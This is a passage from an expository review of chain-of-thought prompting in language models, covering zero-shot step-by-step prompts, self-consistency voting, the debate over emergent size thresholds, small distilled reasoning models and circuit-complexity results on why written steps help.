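1. The first prompt contains the question and the opening of an answer, "Let's think step by step." The model continues from there and writes its reasoning.
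2. The second prompt repeats all of that text and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the phrase, and a program takes the first number as the answer.

Worked examples make the second call unnecessary because they show the model how to end its answer. Without them, the model may end its answer in many different ways, so a program cannot reliably extract the number it gives as the result.

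With "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt, InstructGPT solved 78.7% of the MultiArith problems, up from 17.7%, and 40.7% of those in GSM8K, up from 10.4%. Eight examples with steps did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%, while eight examples without steps reached only 33.8% and 15.6%. The model therefore did much better when it wrote out its steps without any examples than when it answered immediately after eight. The result supports Reynolds and McDonell's earlier suggestion that a prompt often locates an ability the model already has.

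Kojima and colleagues tried 16 sentences on MultiArith, including Reynolds and McDonell's, which is third in the table.

| Opening of the answer | Score on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "First," | 77.3% |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | 72.2% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| no added sentence | 17.7% |
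| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |

The best-performing sentence beat "First," by only about eight problems out of 600, so its wording is not special. The sentences that worked all prompt the model to begin a solution. Irrelevant sentences did not help, so adding just any text before the answer is not enough.

The method did not help everywhere. Scores on two sets of easier arithmetic problems hardly changed, and accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Some of the largest apparent gains came from a poor baseline. On StrategyQA, adding the sentence seemed to raise the score from 12.7% to 54.8%, but these are yes-or-no questions, so guessing should score about 50%. When Kojima and colleagues asked for a direct answer with the words "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% and almost all of the gain disappeared. With the same baseline prompt, adding the sentence still raised the MultiArith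 score from 22.7% to 79.3%.

The model sometimes reached the right answer in its written reasoning, then kept going and ended with a wrong one. In one problem, a group of 15 people, including 8 children, eats at a restaurant where adult meals cost $5 and children eat free. The model correctly calculated that the 7 adults would pay $35, but then added the number of children and answered $43.

Model size mattered here too, and these tests included the original GPT-3 as a base model, which Wei and colleagues had probably not used.

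| Model | Benchmark | Direct answer | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 base, 0.3 billion | MultiArith | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-3 base, 1.3 billion | MultiArith | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-3 base, 6.7 billion | MultiArith | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| GPT-3 base, 175 billion | MultiArith | 3.3% | 19.0% |
| InstructGPT, text-davinci-001 | MultiArith | 8.0% | 47.8% |
| InstructGPT, text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% |
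| PaLM, 8 billion | GSM8K | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | GSM8K | 7.0% | 10.5% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | GSM8K | 12.5% | 43.0% |

Five other models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, from GPT-2 to Meta's OPT, stayed below 4% on MultiArith with or without the sentence.

The 175-billion-parameter base model did respond to the instruction, and with eight worked examples it reached 44.3%. The effect therefore does not require tuning to follow instructions, as players' experience with AI Dungeon had suggested. But tuning raised scores considerably. With the same instruction, one InstructGPT version scored two and a half times as high as the large base model and the other four times as high, though both are presumably the same size as that model. PaLM 62B gained 20 points on GSM8K from eight worked examples and under 4 from the instruction, so a researcher who tried only the instruction would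 have concluded that a model must be much larger to benefit.

### Self-consistency

Greedy decoding produces one solution, and a slip early on can spoil it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had the model solve each problem many times and took a vote. Their method, called self-consistency, works as follows:

1. Prompt the model with worked examples, as in ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.
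2. Generate $m$ solutions, choosing each token partly at random so that the solutions differ.
3. Extract the final answer $a_i$ from each solution and set the reasoning aside.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

In symbols, the method returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if solution $i$ ended in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The sum is simply the number of votes for $a$.

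In one of their examples, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must work out how far he rides between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM 540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. When it sampled solutions instead, it reached the correct answer, 25, in two different ways. The table below adds another wrong solution, with the answer 45, and gives each solution an invented probability to show how the vote works.

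| Solution | Answer | Probability | Expected votes out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 − 20 = 40 | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| 60 − 20 − 15 = 25 | 25 | 25% | 10 |
| 60 − 15 = 45, then 45 − 20 = 25 | 25 | 25% | 10 |
| 60 − 15 = 45 | 45 | 20% | 8 |

The most probable single solution is wrong, but two other solutions both lead to 25, which wins with 20 votes to 12 and 8. Wang and colleagues expected this to be common, since a problem can have several valid solutions that end in the same answer, while wrong solutions tend to end in different ones. When wrong solutions agree, voting makes things worse. If most of the probability were on 40, generating more solutions would make that wrong answer more certain to win.

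Taking a majority vote over 40 solutions per question raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, and Codex's from 60.1% to 78.0%. LaMDA 137B went from 17.1% to 27.7% and UL2 from 4.1% to 7.3%. The larger models gained more points, although UL2's score grew by the largest proportion. Voting also works without worked examples. Kojima and colleagues combined it with the sentence "Let's think step by step" and raised PaLM 540B's score from 43.0% to 70.1%.

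Like Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, self-consistency chooses an answer without access to the correct one, but it needs no second trained model. Wang and colleagues tried keeping the solution to which the model assigned the highest probability, but this helped much less than voting. The share of solutions that agreed with the winning answer closely tracked accuracy, so a split vote is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong.

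Generating forty solutions takes about forty times as much computation as generating one, though Wang and colleagues found that 5 or 10 usually gave most of the benefit. The method also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, because voting can't choose between essays that each get one vote.

Voting also improved results on some tasks where chain-of-thought prompting alone did harm. On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, chain-of-thought prompting lowered PaLM 540B's score from 85.8% to 81.0%, and voting raised it to 88.4%. The comparison with direct answering favours voting, however, because the model generated 40 solutions for the vote and only one direct answer.

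### BIG-Bench Hard

Most of the evidence so far comes from arithmetic. BIG-Bench Hard covers a wider range of tasks, from working out dates to evaluating logical expressions. Suzgun and colleagues created it in 2022 by selecting 23 of the most difficult tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they kept only tasks with human scores for comparison, at least 103 examples and answers that a program could mark, and removed every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater. GPT-3, PaLM and Google's internal dense and mixture-of-experts models had all fallen short of the average rater on the remaining tasks when asked for the answer directly.

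Suzgun and colleagues chose these tasks because direct answers to them were poor. This makes the benchmark a natural test for chain-of-thought prompting, but it also favours the method, because any better prompt had plenty of room to improve on the direct answers.

Date Understanding, one of the 23 tasks, had already appeared in Wei and colleagues' experiments. A typical question gives the date of a concert, says that it was moved to today, and asks for the date ten days ago. Reasoning steps made almost no difference to PaLM 8B, which scored 12.9% without them and 13.1% with them. PaLM 62B rose from 29.8% to 44.7% and PaLM 540B from 49.0% to 65.3%. The benefit again appeared only in the larger models, but it added to gains they already made with size when answering directly.

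*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which presents a harder successor to the benchmark, points out that most of the original problems need only a few steps of reasoning and that some have shortcuts. For example, in a task about naming shapes from drawing commands, the answer is "triangle" whenever there are three L commands. A model can score highly on such a task by using the pattern, with or without a written chain of thought.

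### The claim of a threshold

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) treated these results as an example of emergence. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They applied the same term to a prompting method that is useless or harmful in small models and helps only above a certain size. They reported that chain-of-thought prompting beats standard prompting only from about $10^{23}$ FLOP of training compute, or roughly 100 billion parameters.

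The figure of "roughly 100 billion" parameters is based on a graph of LaMDA's scores on math problems. LaMDA had no size between 8 and 68 billion parameters, and the 68-billion model was the smallest to benefit. The figure therefore rounds 68 billion up considerably, and the true threshold for LaMDA could be anywhere between 8 and 68 billion. The paper's list of thresholds shows how much the figure varies.

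| Method and task | Smallest model that benefited | Parameters | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting, math word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Self-consistency | LaMDA | 68 billion | $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, StrategyQA | PaLM | 62 billion | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ |
| "Let's think step by step" | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
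| Scratchpad after training, 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | $8.9 \times 10^{19}$ |

A model's parameter count is also an imperfect guide to the compute used to train it. Google trained PaLM 62B on far more text than OpenAI used for GPT-3, so the two took almost the same amount of compute although GPT-3 is nearly three times as large. This may be part of why PaLM 62B did so much better than LaMDA 68B, which took less than half as much compute. But neither parameters nor compute accounts for the results with Codex. Wang and colleagues used two versions that they describe as having 175 billion parameters, and with the same examples one scored 14.6% on GSM8K and the other 60.1%.

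Wei, Tay and colleagues wrote that better training data might produce the same ability in a smaller model and that they were not claiming any particular scale was required. Readers often repeated the threshold without that caution, and researchers later disputed both the threshold and the suddenness of the jump.

Even taken at face value, the threshold applies only to getting written steps by prompting. Prompting for steps lowered the GSM8K score of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, but Cobbe and colleagues had already trained a model of about that size on written solutions, and it benefited greatly from writing steps.

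## Whether the size threshold is real

A test score can shoot up while the model behind it improves steadily. In the toy model from *NN Inner Monologue*, a solution whose steps each succeed with probability $p$ has a $p^n$ chance of getting all $n$ right. For five steps, this gives:

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
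| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

If a problem takes five steps and every step must be right, raising per-step accuracy from 50% to 60% adds 5 points to the final score, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 26. A researcher who tested only a model at 50% and a larger one at 90% would see the score go from 3% to 59%, and might conclude that the larger model had a new ability. Wide gaps between model sizes were normal in 2022. PaLM came in three sizes, GPT-3 in four and LaMDA in five, and the next size up was often several times larger.

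People who used GPT-3 had noticed the pattern before Google published its results. In November 2021 the pseudonymous writer nost argued on LessWrong, in *larger language models may disappoint you*, that making models larger mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already have. A commenter replied that in their own experiments, larger models were dramatically better at solving math problems in multiple steps, while "accuracy of solving the problem in a single step increases more continuously". The commenter illustrated this with a 100-token task in which a single bad token causes failure. A model that gets 90% of tokens right almost never completes the task, one at 99% completes it 37% of the time, and one at 99.9% about 90%.

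In reply, nost pointed out that ordinary writing is also a long sequence of tokens, yet its quality improves smoothly as models grow. An odd word rarely ruins a paragraph, and even small models nearly always choose an acceptable word. The formula therefore produces an apparent jump only when a larger model moves $p$ through the range where $p^n$ changes quickly.

### Smooth progress and all-or-nothing scores

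Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), turned this idea into a general argument against emergence. They start from the finding that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly with its number of parameters, $N$. The chance of getting one token right then rises smoothly too. If an answer has $L$ tokens and counts only when all of them are right, then

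$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx \left[\exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)\right]^{L}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ a negative one. The part in square brackets is the chance of getting one token right, so this is $p^n$ again, with the tokens of the answer in place of the steps. The formula treats errors as independent, which the researchers acknowledge is false.

The proposed remedy is to count incorrect tokens instead. That number is roughly $L(1-p)$, so it falls by the same amount for every ten-point improvement in $p$, as in the last column of the table. If this explanation were right, changing the metric should turn the jump into a steady slope without changing the model's answers.

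"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest size, but the number of wrong tokens fell steadily across all four. The paper also used many more test questions, because a short test can't distinguish a model that is right once in a thousand tries from one that is never right. On the longer test, even the smallest model scored above chance.

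Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at published results from BIG-Bench. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact match with the right answer and multiple-choice accuracy, neither of which gives credit for being close. For LaMDA, they replaced multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. They also deliberately created jumps in networks that compress and reconstruct images. These networks improve smoothly with size, but they seem to gain the ability abruptly if a researcher counts only the images whose error is below a chosen cutoff.

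The arithmetic result is convincing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) explains why the Brier result is weaker. On a four-option test in which each letter is right equally often, a model that is always certain of A gets a Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), and a model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 may only mean that the model has stopped being unjustifiably confident.

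Wei, Tay and colleagues had discussed partial credit in their 2022 paper on emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models assigned more probability to the right answers as they grew, even while their accuracy stayed flat. But they considered the lack of partial credit at best an incomplete explanation, because abilities also emerged on many classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a category, and the probabilities did not let them predict the size at which accuracy would rise. All-or-nothing scoring is also often what a user needs, since a sum with even one incorrect digit is wrong.

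Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but they did not rule out emergent abilities in large models. The dispute remains unsettled. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

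### Why the two curves cross

The claim about chain-of-thought prompting differs from those Schaeffer and colleagues tested because it involves two curves that cross, one for direct answers and one for answers with steps. On GSM8K, writing steps lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones.

Rescaling the scores cannot remove a crossing if it keeps better scores above worse ones. PaLM 8B will still score higher when it answers directly, and PaLM 540B will still score higher when it writes out steps first. A metric that used different information could change the order. For example, a researcher could sample many chains of thought and average the probability that the model assigns to the right answer at the end of each. Schaeffer and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of prompt, so their experiments don't show whether such a metric would change the order.

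A crossing does not require a jump, however. Two smooth curves will cross if one starts lower and rises faster. If a direct answer is right with probability $d$, writing $n$ steps helps when

$$p^n > d, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > d^{1/n}$$

Applying this to PaLM's GSM8K scores, on the simplifying assumption that every problem takes five steps, gives the following.

| Model | Direct answer | With steps | Implied success per step | Success per step needed to match the direct answer |
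|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 4.9% | 4.1% | 53% | 55% |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6% | 29.9% | 79% | 63% |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% | 89% | 71% |

The smallest model's per-step accuracy is just below the required rate, and the other two models are well above it. An improvement in per-step accuracy from about half to about four-fifths between 8 and 62 billion parameters is enough to produce this result, even without an abrupt change. Real benchmarks mix short and long problems, so the per-step rates are only illustrative.

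The formula also fits how the crossing moves with problem difficulty. A one-step problem has $n = 1$, so writing the step out gives no advantage, and the large models gained nothing on such problems. PaLM 8B already benefited on easier multi-step problems, going from 4.2% to 15.8%. If those problems take two steps, the model needs to get only about 20% of its steps right to beat its direct answers.

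The harm to small models may come partly from the scoring. Many of their chains of thought never reached an answer, and the scoring program marked these as wrong. Kojima and colleagues' second prompt avoids this by making the model give a number. With their method, PaLM 8B's score on GSM8K changed little, while PaLM 540B still gained about 30 points. The prompts also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring. Still, it suggests that the large models' gain in the 2022 finding is more robust than the small models' loss, and that whether steps hurt small models depends on how researchers collect the answer.

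### A threshold in loss instead of size

Du and colleagues, at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, agree that some abilities have a threshold but argue that it lies in pretraining loss rather than size. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average, over the tokens in the text, of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of 11%, and 2.0 to about 14%.

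"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports results for models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested on twelve benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four (GSM8K, a Chinese translation of it, and the exam-question collections MMLU and C-Eval), all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then gradually improved. Scores plotted against loss lay on the same curve for all three sizes, so a small model trained long enough to reach a given loss did as well as a larger one that had reached it sooner.

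The GSM8K tests used chain-of-thought prompts, so the result is directly relevant to the 2022 claim. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and none scored clearly above chance on those four benchmarks. The 6-billion-parameter models in that group were trained on at most 250 billion tokens, while a model of the same size trained on 3 trillion tokens passed the threshold.

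This explains why the limit looked like one of size in 2022. With the number of training tokens fixed, loss depends on the number of parameters in a regular way:

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and $N_0$ and $\alpha_N$ are constants that researchers fit to the data. If an ability appears when the loss falls below $\eta$, the model needs at least

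$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha_N}$$

parameters. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens, so within that family only the larger models could reach a low loss. More training text lowers the loss at every size, and the number of parameters needed falls with it.

Wei, Tay and colleagues had already suggested looking at emergence this way, and plotted MMLU scores against how well DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models predicted Wikipedia text. But the models that predicted the text better had also used more training compute, so the plots could not show which mattered. Du and colleagues separated size from loss by varying the amount of training text.

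"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" offers limited evidence about chain-of-thought prompting. It did not test direct answers on GSM8K, so it shows when models begin to solve the problems with steps, but not when steps begin to beat direct answers. In response to Schaeffer and colleagues, it repeated its analysis with continuous metrics and still found the threshold, but only for the two exam benchmarks. It did not repeat the analysis for GSM8K, whose long solutions are the kind of answer for which $p^n$ predicts a flat stretch followed by a rise. The threshold loss of 2.2 applies only to the paper's own tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese text, so someone else's model could have a loss of 2.2 and be much better or worse.

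### Chance differences between training runs

Almost every result in this debate comes from training a model once at each size. A second run with the same data and settings might turn out differently, because it would start from different random parameters and see the data in a different order. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of copies of small transformers to find out how much this matters.

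In one task, models trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, copies of the same model split into two groups, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that mostly failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful copies rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once the successful group became the larger one. A researcher who trained only one model per size would probably have seen a sudden jump in performance.

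Suppose, for example, that 10% of training runs succeed at a small size, 50% at a medium size and 90% at a large one. A researcher who trains one model at each size has an 81% chance of seeing a clean switch from failure to success. The medium model will succeed in half of those cases, so two careful teams could report different thresholds for the same ability.

Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they measured the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, which varies continuously, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split. They also found a true minimum size. Single-layer models never managed the longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful copies appeared abruptly at three layers. But this minimum was well below the size at which most copies succeeded, so a jump in a single series of models can greatly overstate how large a model has to be.

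Repeating this with large models would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the final attention layer and output layer with random numbers, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU questions, some copies of the smaller model scored near 0% and the rest scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The larger model's copies all scored about 25% or higher. The copies near 0% had failed to learn to answer in multiple-choice form, a much simpler skill than reasoning.

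None of these experiments used chain-of-thought prompting, and chance is a poor explanation for why it hurt the small models and helped the large ones. Across three separately trained families, all seven models with 8 billion parameters or fewer did worse on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting than without it, and all five with known sizes of 62 billion or more did better. Chance could well have affected the size at which each family began to benefit, since nobody trained a second PaLM 62B to see whether it would do as well as the first.

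### What else changed with size

The GPT-3 models that Wei, Wang and colleagues compared on GSM8K differed in training as well as size. The three smaller models came from OpenAI's first generation of InstructGPT, but the 175-billion-parameter model was text-davinci-002, from a later generation that was trained considerably differently. OpenAI's model index lists text-davinci-002 as a descendant of a code-writing model.

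In Kojima and colleagues' results, text-davinci-002 with the instruction to think step by step scored 31 points higher on MultiArith than the largest first-generation model, although the two are presumably the same size. The rise on GSM8K from 2.4% at 6.7 billion parameters to 46.9% at 175 billion therefore reflects both size and training, and the two scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

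The original GPT-3 base models make a fairer comparison because OpenAI did not tune any of them. With the same instruction, only the largest gained much on MultiArith, about 16 points. The largest model therefore still has an advantage without tuning, but a much smaller one. The larger models also used more training compute, so size may not be the only cause.

Comparisons between model families also suggest that training matters. Wei, Tay and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA 137B and GPT-3 175B did about as well as guessing, while PaLM 62B did better. They suggest that PaLM may have benefited from training text with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and from splitting numbers into single digits. Finding out which of these mattered would have required retraining the model with one change at a time, which they considered too expensive.

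### Small models that reason

The same 2022 paper describes another size threshold that later work lowered. Google researchers had found that training models to follow instructions hurt the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only those with 68 billion or more. Soon afterwards, another team got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models.

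The 100-billion-parameter threshold for chain-of-thought reasoning no longer holds either. One reason is that smaller models are trained on more text, which was enough for Du and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model without any tuning. Another is distillation, or training a small model on the output of a larger one. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and six smaller dense models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them written solutions from R1. DeepSeek tested them on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing is nearly useless. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a far more general model not trained to write long chains of thought, scored 9.3% in the same comparison.

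Reinforcement learning can improve small models further. In November 2025, researchers at the Chinese company Weibo reported that VibeThinker-1.5B, trained first on a variety of written solutions and then by reinforcement learning, scored 74.4% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 70.0% for R1 itself. It did much worse than R1 on graduate-level science questions. These are developers' own figures, and the researchers trained the model for competition mathematics. Still, the model solves most of the AIME problems by writing out steps and is less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, so such reasoning does not always require 100 billion parameters.

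It does not show that the 2022 measurements were wrong, because those concerned prompting. As nost argued, a prompted model has to work out what the user wants and then be able to do it, and larger models are better at both. Training a model on a task removes most of the need to guess what the user wants. In nost's example, BERT-Large, which is about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well as GPT-3 on most of the tasks in OpenAI's paper once researchers had trained it for each one. Cobbe and colleagues' small model, which gained from writing steps after training on solutions, fits the same pattern. The small models of 2022 were capable of more step-by-step reasoning than eight examples in a prompt could bring out.

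### Total parameters, active parameters and compute

*NN Inner Monologue* puts the threshold at more than 80 billion "dense" parameters. The word "dense" matters because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Google's Switch-C used about a thousandth of its more than 1.5 trillion, so it would be far above the threshold by total size and far below it by active size. Wei, Tay and colleagues similarly limited their conclusion about MMLU to dense models that cannot look things up, and noted that no single number captures a model's scale.

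DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token, so whether it meets the 100-billion-parameter threshold depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. Two smaller reasoning models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, are well under the threshold by either count, and both write long chains of thought.

The other version of the 2022 threshold, about $10^{23}$ FLOP of training compute, has held up better. The LaMDA figure below comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues, and the others use the usual estimate of six FLOP per active parameter per token. The figures exclude the later training that turned some of these models into reasoning models.

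| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 68B, smallest LaMDA to benefit in 2022 | 68 billion | 68 billion | not needed here | $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Du and colleagues' 6B model | 6 billion | 6 billion | 3 trillion | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, from which DeepSeek's smallest distilled model descends | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ |
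| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 36 trillion | $7.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ |

The small models have fewer parameters than the large models of 2022, but their developers trained them on ten to over a hundred times as much text as GPT-3, and so used about as much compute as Google and OpenAI did on those large models. The newer results therefore contradict the older ones less than the parameter counts suggest.

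$10^{23}$ FLOP is not a firm limit either. Du and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model used at most $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and they report that it too began to improve on GSM8K once its loss fell below 2.2. A distilled model also benefits from the compute that went into its teacher, which the table does not include.

A dense model and a mixture-of-experts model could have the same pretraining loss and still differ in how well they solve a problem in steps. Pretraining loss may therefore not be a better common measure, even though it doesn't depend on how many parameters are active. Du and colleagues did not test their rule on mixture-of-experts models, and Nakamura and colleagues' results suggest that it would not carry over unchanged.

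## What the extra tokens add to the model's computation

Writing out steps helps a model partly because of the order in which a transformer computes. Size, data and training compute affect how reliably the model takes each step, but they don't explain why taking steps helps, since the same network that writes "23 - 20 = 3" fails when it answers immediately.

GPT-3's 96 layers run one after another, and each can use only what the layers below it have computed. Within a layer, the network processes all the tokens in parallel, so a longer question adds parallel work but no layers. If each operation in a calculation depends on the result of the one before, the network can complete only a limited number of them in one pass, however much arithmetic it does in total.

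Writing a token removes this limit. The result leaves the top layer, joins the text and enters the bottom layer again, with all 96 layers ahead of it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. Forty written tokens allow up to 3,840 layers of computation in sequence. However, only the chosen token travels from the top of the network back to the bottom, and a choice from GPT-3's list of about 50,000 tokens carries at most 16 bits of information. The model has to put whatever the next stage needs into the text. (Networks that loop through their own layers before writing anything gain depth another way, which *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares with written steps.)

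### Five cups

Suppose five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row, and a model is given a list of six swaps and must find the final order. If the model writes out its steps, it can give the order after each swap.

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 1 and 5 | B E D A C |
| 2 and 4 | B A D E C |
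| 1 and 4 | E A D B C |

The model needs only the previous row and the next swap to write each row. The work per row is almost the same for six swaps as for six thousand, although the model must locate the next swap in a longer text.

A model that answers at once has to track all the swaps before it writes the first letter. It could apply one swap per layer, but combining swaps in pairs is faster. The first two swaps amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, as do the next two and the last two. The network can work out these three rearrangements in parallel and then combine them. Each round halves the list, so 6 swaps take 3 rounds, 1,000 take 10 and a million take 20. A deep network can handle many swaps this way, but the number of rounds grows with the list while the number of layers stays fixed, so a long enough list will need more rounds than the network can perform.

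Some problems have a shortcut that needs no extra rounds. In the coin puzzle from 2022, the model can count the flips and check whether the total is odd, and a transformer layer can count by averaging over the whole text. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the five-cup problem, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists.

The number of steps needed may also depend on what the model finds along the way. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, give the example of a search, which chooses each move based on the result of the last and stops when it reaches its target. A forward pass applies a fixed sequence of operations and cannot run longer if the search has not reached its target, but a model that writes out its steps can continue the search by generating more tokens.

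### What the theorems prove

Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which tests whether most of its inputs are 1. The class $\mathsf{NC}^1$ contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs and the number of layers grows at most logarithmically with input length. The number of rounds grows at this logarithmic rate when a network combines swaps in pairs. Everything in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is also in $\mathsf{NC}^1$. Most researchers believe that $\mathsf{NC}^1$ is larger, but nobody has proved it.

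A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. This assumes that its depth is fixed, its width grows at most polynomially, and it has "log precision", meaning that the number of bits it uses to store each number is proportional to the logarithm of the text's length.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied this limit to evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They used whole numbers modulo a prime $p$, so that each number could be a single token. In plain words, they proved that for any fixed depth, some expression is too long for the network to evaluate at once, even if the network may be much wider for longer expressions. Formally, if $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$, then for every prime $p$, depth $L$ and polynomial $Q$ there is a length $n$ such that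 no log-precision transformer with

$$\text{depth } L \quad \text{and} \quad \text{width } d \leq Q(n)$$

answers every expression of length up to $n$ correctly. The theorem for equations has the same form, with the number of variables in place of the length.

A small network is enough if it writes out the steps. For any maximum length, Feng and colleagues constructed a transformer with five layers and a constant width that simplifies an expression one operation at a time and always reaches the right result. Four layers are enough for the equations. They extended this result to dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller ones and reusing the results, as in finding the fewest edits that turn one string of letters into another. This theorem also assumes that the number of subproblems grows only polynomially, that each depends on a limited number of earlier results and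 input tokens, and that a small network can closely approximate each update.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how many steps a model needs. The answer depends on how the number of intermediate tokens, $t(n)$, grows with the input length, $n$. The middle column below illustrates the growth rates, ignoring constant factors.

| Intermediate tokens | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can solve |
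|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| about $\log n$ | 10 | at most the problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| about $n$ | 1,000 | every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve |
| about $n^2$ | 1 million | also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| any polynomial in $n$ | varies | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

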